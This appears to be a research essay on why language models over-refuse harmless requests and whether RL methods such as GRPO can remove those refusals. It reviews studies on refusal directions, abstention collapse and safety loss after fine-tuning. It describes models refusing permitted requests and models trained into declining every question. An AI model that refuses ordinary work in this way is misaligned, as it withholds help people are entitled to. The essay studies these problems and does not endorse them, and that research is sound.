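Suppose a model answers a harmless request once in 1,000 tries, and training draws eight responses each time it visits the request. The chance that at least one of the eight is an answer is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8 percent.

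Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give a formula for the chance that a group of responses contains both kinds:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Here G is the number of responses in the group, and p is the chance that any one of them is the desired kind. The paper uses the formula for safe and unsafe responses, but it works equally well for answers and refusals.

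| Chance that the model answers | Mixed groups, 8 samples | Mixed groups, 64 samples | Visits needed for an even chance of one answer, 8 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | nearly 100% | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 47% | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6% | 87 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.6% | about 870 |

Drawing more samples helps, but for rare answers it gains little over visiting the request more often.

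Which rows matter depends on how consistently models refuse. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put 7,664 requests from public tests to six commercial models. When a model refused a supposedly harmless request, Jordan repeated the request four more times. Only 2 to 15 percent of these requests, depending on the model, got a mix of refusals and answers. The figures are rough, because the judges disagreed most about borderline responses, and a looser rule for counting refusals raises them to between 22 and 35 percent. Even so, although the models answered most harmless requests, they usually refused again when asked one they had already refused.

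Four samples are too few, however, to distinguish a stubborn refusal from a fairly weak one. A model that answers a request one time in ten will refuse four times in a row 66 percent of the time, yet training would find an answer on most visits to that request. It would take about 3,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an answer that occurs once in 1,000.

Training the model also can't correct refusals that come from a separate classifier. In Jordan's test, about half of Claude Opus 5's refusals came from a classifier that blocked the request before the model could finish a response.

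### What a group of refusals teaches

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against the others that the model gave to the same request:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all eight responses are refusals and each earns −5, the average is −5 and every advantage is zero, so the update changes nothing. The same would happen if each earned +5. (Programmers add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *BV-Blend* (2026) includes a short proof that the advantages are zero for any uniform reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises engineers to monitor how much rewards vary within groups, because a flat training loss doesn't mean that the model has finished learning.

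This problem is common in mathematics, where a model often gets every attempt at a problem right or every attempt wrong. In the experiments in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), every attempt received the same reward in 28 to 45 percent of groups. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. A weaker model would fail more problems completely and also score worse, so the correlation can't show how much the missing signal hurt performance.

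When one answer appears among seven refusals and earns more reward than they do, GRPO reinforces it strongly. The answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.6, however small the difference in reward.

Other methods compare each response's reward with rewards from the whole batch of requests. *REINFORCE++* (2025) does this, partly on the grounds that GRPO rewards a response for beating others to the same request rather than for being good. Suppose refusals of a harmless request earn 0, while rewards across the batch average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Each refusal then gets an advantage of −2, so training pushes against refusing every time the request comes up, even if the model never answers it.

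The push has little effect on a refusal that is nearly certain. Suppose a model has only two options, answers once in 1,000 tries and earns 1 for answering. Under the usual softmax rule, the shared baseline raises its preference for answering by an average of 0.0025 per visit, multiplied by the learning rate, and GRPO raises it by 0.0026. The shared baseline does this in tiny, steady steps, while GRPO changes nothing on more than 99 percent of visits and occasionally makes a jump of 0.33. Both are slow because the model so rarely answers, which is a problem for policy-gradient methods generally.

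Penalizing refusals also doesn't teach the model what to do instead. Suppose nine-tenths of its responses begin with an apology, nearly all the rest are blunt refusals, and one in 1,000 is an answer. Penalizing the apologies raises the model's preference for blunt refusals 99 times as much as its preference for answers. The model would start answering regularly only after training had reduced each common way of refusing.

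Chen, Zhang and colleagues observed a similar problem in reverse when they used GRPO to make reasoning models safer. In half of the groups of eight responses to harmful requests, every response was unsafe, so those groups gave no training signal. On difficult requests, the models kept giving unsafe responses, which became more varied as training went on. The researchers attribute this to the entropy bonus, which rewards variety of any kind.

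Several methods restore a signal to groups whose responses all get the same reward. He and colleagues include imaginary rewards in the group's average, so that a group of failures gets negative advantages, and this raised math accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried three other methods for the same problem, but none improved safety more than plain GRPO did. Their models apparently needed to be shown a safe response, and a model that always refuses may likewise need to be shown a helpful one.

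### Learning from similar requests

The arithmetic so far applies if the model learns about each request separately. But because the weights are shared, learning to answer one request can make the model more likely to answer similar ones, just as refusals can spread. If that raised the chance of answering an almost always refused request from 1 in 1,000 to 20 in 1,000, the share of groups with both answers and refusals would rise from 0.8 to 15 percent, and GRPO could then reinforce the answers.

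The best evidence that this works in practice comes from *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on adversarial harmful requests and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A response earned a reward of 1 if it was safe and didn't refuse a harmless request, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used a batch-wide baseline and supplied no written answers. They also tested versions in which a second model reads the first response and, if it finds a problem, writes advice for revising it.

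| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Hard OR-Bench requests refused | Harmless FORTRESS requests refused | Attacks that succeeded, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.3% | 6.0% | 26.5% |
| Original, with a fixed sentence naming any error | 28.2% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Original, with advice from an untrained second model | 18.3% | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.9% | 5.2% | 12.2% |
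| After reinforcement learning, with a trained adviser | 9.9% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

Reinforcement learning alone cut refusals on the hard OR-Bench set by almost three-quarters, and the model also became safer. This result is strong evidence against the idea that over-refusal generally sustains itself. A model that refuses 45 percent of the requests in a test must be answering many similar ones, and the grader can reward those answers.

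The result is consistent with a narrower version of the avoidance reading. Nobody knows how often the original model refused each request, so the improvement may have come from requests that it sometimes answered. The remaining refusals could be on requests that it consistently refused, although some may be correct refusals of requests that the benchmark mislabeled as harmless. The training requests came from the same benchmark as the hard test, and refusals on FORTRESS, a test from a different source, barely changed, though their rate was already low.

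After reading a fixed sentence correctly stating that it had refused a harmless request, the model still refused in roughly six in ten cases, which gives some idea of how firm the original refusals were. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs a reason to write something that looks risky.

### When sharing spreads the refusal

Reinforcement learning can also spread refusals, as imitating example answers does. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with wrong answers instead of harmful ones. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses a fixed number, and declining to answer earns 0. With a penalty of 4, as in the earlier example about household poisons, a model should answer only when it has more than an 80 percent chance of being right.

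Under certain conditions, training provably pushes a model toward declining every question. The proof requires that answering every question loses points on average and that the model's decisions about different questions depend on the same few internal quantities. Because those quantities are shared, penalties on hard questions also make the model decline easy ones. If each question had its own independent setting, the model would learn to answer the ones it could solve. As the model declines more often, its average reward rises toward zero, the score for declining, so the training curve looks like progress.

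The penalty developers usually add for drifting too far from the original model may not prevent this. In the proof, the penalty's effect on training weakens by the same factor as the reward's, so both vanish as answers become rare.

In a live test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering within ten training steps, even on questions it could demonstrably still solve, and the researchers measured both forces at zero. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually began to recover, consistent with the theory's prediction that the collapse is long but temporary.

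This is close to learned avoidance, since penalties for some answers suppressed others that would have earned points, and training then couldn't correct the mistake because those answers no longer appeared. But the penalties for wrong answers never ended, so the experiment doesn't reproduce what the dogs faced after the experimenters turned off the shock. Che and colleagues also note that an ordinary language model doesn't meet the conditions of their proof for whole written responses. They did not study refusals of harmless requests.

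In GRPO, when answers are rare, a lone wrong answer gets an advantage of −√7 whether the penalty is 1 point or 4, so the size of the designer's penalty has no effect. In the poison example, three-quarters of the answers would be helpful and a quarter harmful. GRPO would then push the model toward answering all the questions, although the designer's scoring rates that as worse than refusing. This could correct over-refusal but also make the model less safe than its developers intended.

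### Exploring in the reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can consider a risky reading of a request without acting on it. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Taeyoun Kim and Aviral Kumar train a model to do this. They first tested four existing models on 1,000 harmful requests and found that the models rarely explored unsafe ideas in their reasoning, and that when they did, their answers tended to become unsafe. Kim and Kumar concluded that the reasoning was often a "rubber stamp" on a decision the model had already reached, so the model could refuse an ambiguous request without working out what the user wanted.

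Kim and Kumar's model, SEAR, has 1.5 billion parameters. On harmful requests, it receives one reward for harmful reasoning, capped at 0.3 so that the model has no incentive to go to extremes, and another for a safe final answer. On harmless requests, it receives a reward for being helpful and not refusing. They trained it using GRPO with eight responses per request.

Training on harmful requests used one reward for the reasoning and one for the answer. Adding them together and applying the total to the whole response did not work well. The answers soon became as safe as they could get, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. This spread to harmless requests and made those answers less helpful. When the researchers stopped updating on responses whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful. It worked to apply each reward only to its own part of the response,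 giving the reasoning and the answer separate advantages.

Kim and Kumar measured safety by how often the models withstood two kinds of automated attack, and compliance by how often they answered requests from three tests of over-refusal. They combined the two rates into a score from 0 to 1.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.930 |
| Same training, one summed reward for the whole response | 0.910 |
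| TARS, 7 billion parameters | 0.909 |
| Same training, reward for the answer only | 0.892 |

TARS is an earlier method that also combines reinforcement learning with written reasoning. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that TARS made models safer while reducing refusals, and that it balanced the two better than supervised training or reinforcement learning without reasoning.

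Kim and Kumar say that SEAR reduces over-refusal, but they base this on a combined score, and a safer model can score higher without refusing less. The score is also a quadratic mean, which favors uneven results. A model with rates of 100 and 80 percent scores 0.906, while one with 90 percent on both scores 0.900. The separate rates appear only as points on a graph, and the differences between the models' scores are small.

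SEAR also doesn't test whether refusals sustain themselves. It rewards exploration only on harmful requests, where the model should still end with a safe answer, so the reward doesn't make the model try answering harmless requests that it always refuses. About a tenth of the harmless training requests came from OR-Bench, so some of the benefit may come from ordinary rewards for answering those. If exploration itself helps, it probably does so by improving the model's judgment about which requests are dangerous.

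### Supplying the missing answers

The most direct remedy, and the closest to response prevention, is to give the model examples of the response it never produces. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did this for safety by combining GRPO with training the model to imitate written safe responses to harmful requests. The share of safe responses rose from 24 to 50 percent, but refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 10.2 to 14.4 percent.

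They then made two changes that applied only to harmless requests. They rewarded usefulness and honesty as well as safety, so that a safe but useless refusal could no longer score well, and they penalized the model for drifting from its original behavior. The new reward alone cut refusals to 6.6 percent and the penalty alone cut them to 7.8 percent, each roughly half the earlier rate. The two changes together cut refusals to 1.2 percent. The original model had refused only 0.4 percent, so the changes mostly prevented a new habit of refusing, and the results don't show that the same methods would remove an old one.

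If a model already over-refuses, the trainers would supply helpful answers to the harmless requests it refuses, much like Xue and colleagues' matched examples. Chen, Hao and colleagues show mathematically that training on such an answer can still reduce refusal after their remedy removes the part of the update that lies along the refusal direction, as long as some of the update remains.

Another remedy is to revise refusals into answers, as the trained adviser does in Zhang and colleagues' system. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the adviser lowered refusals on OR-Bench's hard prompts only from 11.9 to 9.9 percent, although it made the system much safer. Training on a revised answer teaches the model to respond well after receiving advice, which is not quite the same as answering the original request, so the adviser is still needed after training.

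Trainers could also start with requests that the model sometimes answers and move gradually to those it nearly always refuses, as in exposure therapy. He and colleagues used a related idea in mathematics, choosing problems of middling difficulty so that the model would get some right and some wrong. Common practice tends to do less for the hardest cases. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one method that replaces groups of responses with identical rewards and another that predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. This saves computing time, but if a model refuses a harmless request every time, such a method would drop the request that most needs correcting.

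A finer-grained reward can help without any new samples, because refusals no longer all get the same score. Under OpenAI's safe-completions, for example, a refusal that offers useful alternatives scores higher than a bare one. GRPO can then reward the more useful refusal, and the model might progress from there to a partial answer and then a full one. But GRPO also magnifies small differences in score. If seven refusals score 0.10 and the eighth scores 0.11 because the grader is inconsistent, the eighth still gets the full advantage of 2.6.

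### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have measured a model's refusal rate on each of a set of harmless requests and then tracked each rate through continued reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues measured only average refusal rates before and after training. Che and colleagues tracked the collapse, but in a model that was avoiding wrong answers.

A clean experiment would begin by sampling each request several thousand times, to separate those that the model answers once in ten tries from those that it answers once in 1,000 or never. After checking that the grader prefers helpful answers, researchers would train copies of the model with GRPO under three conditions:

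- only the requests that the model almost always refuses
- those requests together with similar ones that it sometimes answers
- the first set again, with written helpful answers for a short period at the start

Every copy would keep training on harmful requests too, to preserve its safety training.

If refusals sustain themselves, they should barely change in the first condition, and in the third they should fall and stay low after the written answers stop. The second condition would show whether learning from similar requests is enough to overcome even the firmest refusals. If it is, the sampling problem matters little in practice for a developer with a varied collection of harmless requests.

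Running the experiment on two models, one that learned to refuse through penalties and one that learned by imitating refusals, would also show whether penalties leave a more lasting habit. If the two started with equal refusal rates and recovered equally fast, recovery speed would depend on how rarely a model answers rather than on how it learned to refuse.

Developers could answer part of the question from finished training runs. If their records include every sampled response, they could check whether the requests that got no helpful answer early in training are the ones the model still refuses at the end.

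## What the easy removal of refusals shows

Solomon and Wynne's dogs became famous because their avoidance was so hard to end. Refusals in language models are much easier to end, since a little further training can greatly reduce them. If over-refusal were learned avoidance, it should be hard to end too, so the comparison with the dogs seems to fail.

This objection assumes that over-refusals are as easy to remove as refusals of harmful requests, and that training away refusals resembles the extinction procedure the dogs went through. Both assumptions are doubtful.

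### How a model represents refusal

As a language model processes a request, each layer of the network produces thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result is a direction, meaning the pattern of changes that leads from harmless requests to harmful ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed the direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. One model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

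If one internal quantity largely controls refusal, that would explain why refusals are easy to remove. A modest shift in that quantity could weaken all of them at once, however the model learned them.

Later work complicated this picture. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do, as well as mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

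Yet adding almost any of the 11 directions had the same effect. On 200 test prompts, half of which the models should have refused, it usually made them refuse over 90 percent of each half. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, but Joad and colleagues saw a similar trade-off at weaker strengths. The wording of the refusals did differ. For example, the direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't one.

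They then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that are each active for only a few inputs. A small core of features appeared in all kinds of refusal, and many rarer features set the style. When the researchers suppressed the direction for harmful requests, safety refusals mostly disappeared, including mistaken ones, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the incomplete or impossible requests.

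Mistaken refusals may be more distinct from correct ones than this suggests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" The direction for these over-refusals varied from task to task and had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Suppressing the general refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests more than over-refusals. A correction fitted to each task eliminated the over-refusals and weakened refusals of harmful requests less.

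So evidence that refusals of harmful requests are easy to remove may not apply to over-refusals. But Maskey and colleagues studied only one model, and tasks that involve processing an alarming sentence may differ from ordinary questions that merely sound alarming. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) had reported that the two kinds of refusal overlap, but that researchers can separate them well enough to reduce over-refusals while keeping most refusals of harmful requests.

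A single word can also set off a refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added alarming words such as "bomb" and neutral words such as "garden" to the same prompts. Compared with the neutral words, the alarming ones shifted the activations in a shared direction in each of eight models. They then ranked about 70,000 words by how far each one shifted the activations. In one model, adding any of the ten top-ranked words to harmless prompts that it almost never refused raised its refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with adding neutral words. In harmless prompts that the models did refuse, replacing one word with a synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model.

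The researchers call this "fear," but they measured only activations and refusals. An alarming word works like a warning signal, which is consistent with the avoidance account but equally consistent with over-broad generalization. Knowing what triggers refusals also doesn't explain why they persist.

### Who supplies the answers

Animals stop avoiding much sooner when an experimenter blocks the avoidance response. Training a model on helpful answers that someone else has written resembles this blocking.

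The arithmetic shows how much this matters. When a model imitates a supplied answer, the simplest form of the update is

change in preference = η × (1 − π(a))

where η is again the learning rate and π(a) the probability of giving that answer. The update is largest when the answer is least likely, whereas under the model's own sampling it almost vanishes for a rare answer. In the earlier example with a learning rate of 0.1, going from 1 in 10,000 to one half took about 50,000 steps. Imitation takes about 50.

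Training on supplied answers would therefore remove a refusal quickly whether the model had learned it from penalties or by copying examples, so easy removal doesn't refute the comparison with the dogs. It would be refuted if a model that had almost always refused certain harmless requests quickly stopped refusing them when trained on its own samples after the penalty ended.

The evidence is incomplete. Reinforcement learning without written answers made one Llama model refuse far less, but the researchers reported only average rates. Kim and Kumar write in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that reinforcement learning with written reasoning has only partly reduced over-refusal in practice.

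Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared how training on supplied answers and training on a model's own samples affect refusals of harmful requests. They gave Qwen 2.5 models 1,418 harmful requests before and after training on mathematics or code. Supervised training on written solutions raised the share of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning lowered it by about 3.

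That average flatters reinforcement learning, because much of the drop came from a mathematics model that had begun by giving harmful answers to about 60 percent of the requests. The fairest comparison is among versions of the same 32-billion-parameter model. Pooling the five sets of requests gives these rates:

| Version of the model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 9.8% |
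| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 13.8% |
| After supervised training, OpenThinker | 25.0% |
| After supervised training, s1.1 | 44.1% |

Refusals did last better when the model learned from its own samples. But the reward depended only on solving the problems, so nothing in training encouraged the model to answer requests it had been refusing. Nothing encouraged the dogs to stop avoiding either, though they kept facing the same situation, while the model's training included no harmful requests.

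Cho and colleagues also work out the best policy that reinforcement learning should reach if it includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. This policy multiplies the original probability of each kind of response by *e* raised to its reward divided by β, the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model answers a harmless request once in 10,000 tries, answering earns 1, refusing earns 0 and β is 0.1. The best policy would answer 69 percent of the time. If such a model kept refusing, it would be because the helpful answer came up too rarely in training to be rewarded, not because of the drift penalty.

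### Refusals that fade without practice

The comparison with blocking doesn't cover every case, because the supervised models in the table became less safe after learning to solve mathematics problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) attributes this kind of loss to drift in the internal representations that support refusal. A dog that learned an unrelated task would get no more experience of staying in the dark compartment, so the avoidance account gives no reason to expect its jumping to fade.

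Alex Turner's argument that prohibitions are weak fits these results better. So does *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), which proposes that models are elastic: they tend to return to the behavior they learned from their original training text, and they return faster the more deeply developers have aligned them. If alignment were a habit that grew stronger with practice, deeper alignment should slow that return.

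Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for this pull. Let S be the share of a model's answers that are safe. In the simplest version, each step of supervised training changes S in proportion to

S(1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

The driving force comes from the new training data. The rebound force comes from the model's own current answers:

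rebound force = −S × N₁ + (1 − S) × N₂

N₁ measures how repetitive the safe answers are, and N₂ does the same for the unsafe ones. Each is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words, so it equals 1 if the answers always continue the same way and 0.25 if four continuations are equally likely. Suppose 90 percent of answers are safe and N₂ is 0.1. If all the safe answers open identically, the rebound force, which is the pull back toward unsafe answers, is −0.89. If the safe answers have four equally common openings, it is about −0.22, or about a quarter as strong.

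Their experiments agreed with the formula. They trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on the more repetitive sets lost their safety faster during later training, even when it used only ordinary instructions. Stock refusals also spread most readily to harmless requests, so repetitive wording seems to make refusals both too broad and too easy to remove.

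Nearly all of this evidence concerns harmful requests. These experiments didn't measure whether over-refusals fade as readily during unrelated training. If they do, that would be strong evidence against the avoidance account.

### Does the avoidance account add anything?

A skeptic can accept the point about supplied answers and use it to argue against the avoidance explanation. If any suitable data removes refusals quickly, then over-refusal depends on what the training data contains, and calling it avoidance explains nothing further.

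Repairs to false refusals support the skeptic. Xue and colleagues' 248 matched examples reduced false refusals far more than 22,000 generic ones did. Kim and Kim changed only the wording of the example refusals. When they moved the stock refusal from the start of each response to the end, Llama 3.1 answered 60 percent of XSTest's harmless questions instead of 39. When they replaced the stock refusal with an explanation of what was wrong with the particular request, it answered 80 percent, compared with 66 percent for a general explanation. The specific explanations also raised compliance with harmful requests slightly, from 2 or 3 percent to 4 or 5.

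The explanation that the data lacked helpful answers doesn't show why the shortage continues after developers have added the right requests and a fair grader. The avoidance account does, because a model that learns from its own samples also produces its own data, and if it keeps refusing, it produces few helpful answers to learn from.

Even so, a model that was never penalized can have the same sampling problem. Unless refusals learned from penalties prove harder to unlearn than equally firm refusals copied from examples, "avoidance" is only a vivid name for that problem. This seems to be the skeptic's strongest argument.

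### Do refusals come back?

Extinguished fear can return with time, in a new place, or after a single shock. The closest result for models is in *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). Training a Llama 3 model to write database queries raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 1.5 to 18.5 percent. Repeated training on a single, carefully selected refusal lowered that to 0 without affecting its skill with databases. A Mistral model's rate rose from 23.6 to 34.5 percent, then fell to 17.0, below its starting rate. The researchers also tested general ability, but not whether the models began refusing harmless requests.

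Huang and colleagues trained models to answer safely, reversed this with further training until the models scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the original training. The longer the original training had lasted, the faster the models relearned, so some of its effect had survived the reversal. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, also from 2026, proposes putting the original model's refusal direction back into the fine-tuned model's weights, without any new examples.

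Refusals may return so easily partly because safety training doesn't create them from nothing. *SafeEvo* (2026) found circuits (groups of connected components) that supported refusal in a Llama 3 model before any safety training. The makeup of these circuits changed gradually during that training.

These results only loosely resemble the return of fear. Huang and colleagues found the same fast relearning for positive and negative movie reviews, so it appears to be a general property of how networks learn, not specific to threat. A model's weights also don't change while it sits unused, so its refusals can't return with time alone as a rat's fear can. Renewal in a new setting is possible in principle. Researchers could train a model without a system prompt to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, then test it with a system prompt, but no one seems to have run this experiment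 on over-refusal.

### Predictions and results

| What happens to the model | Learned avoidance predicts | Over-broad generalization predicts | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers supply helpful answers to harmless look-alikes | Over-refusal falls quickly | Over-refusal falls quickly | It falls quickly |
| The model trains on its own answers, and the grader prefers helpful ones | Little change where it almost always refuses | A fall soon after look-alikes are added | A large average fall; no separate results for the firmest refusals |
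| The model trains on unrelated tasks | Little change | A decline once harmful examples stop | Refusals of harmful requests weaken, mostly after supervised training; over-refusal not measured |
| Trainers repeat the original safety training after reversing it | Fast return, as with fear | Fast return, if earlier training leaves a trace | Fast return of safe answers, and of unrelated behavior too |
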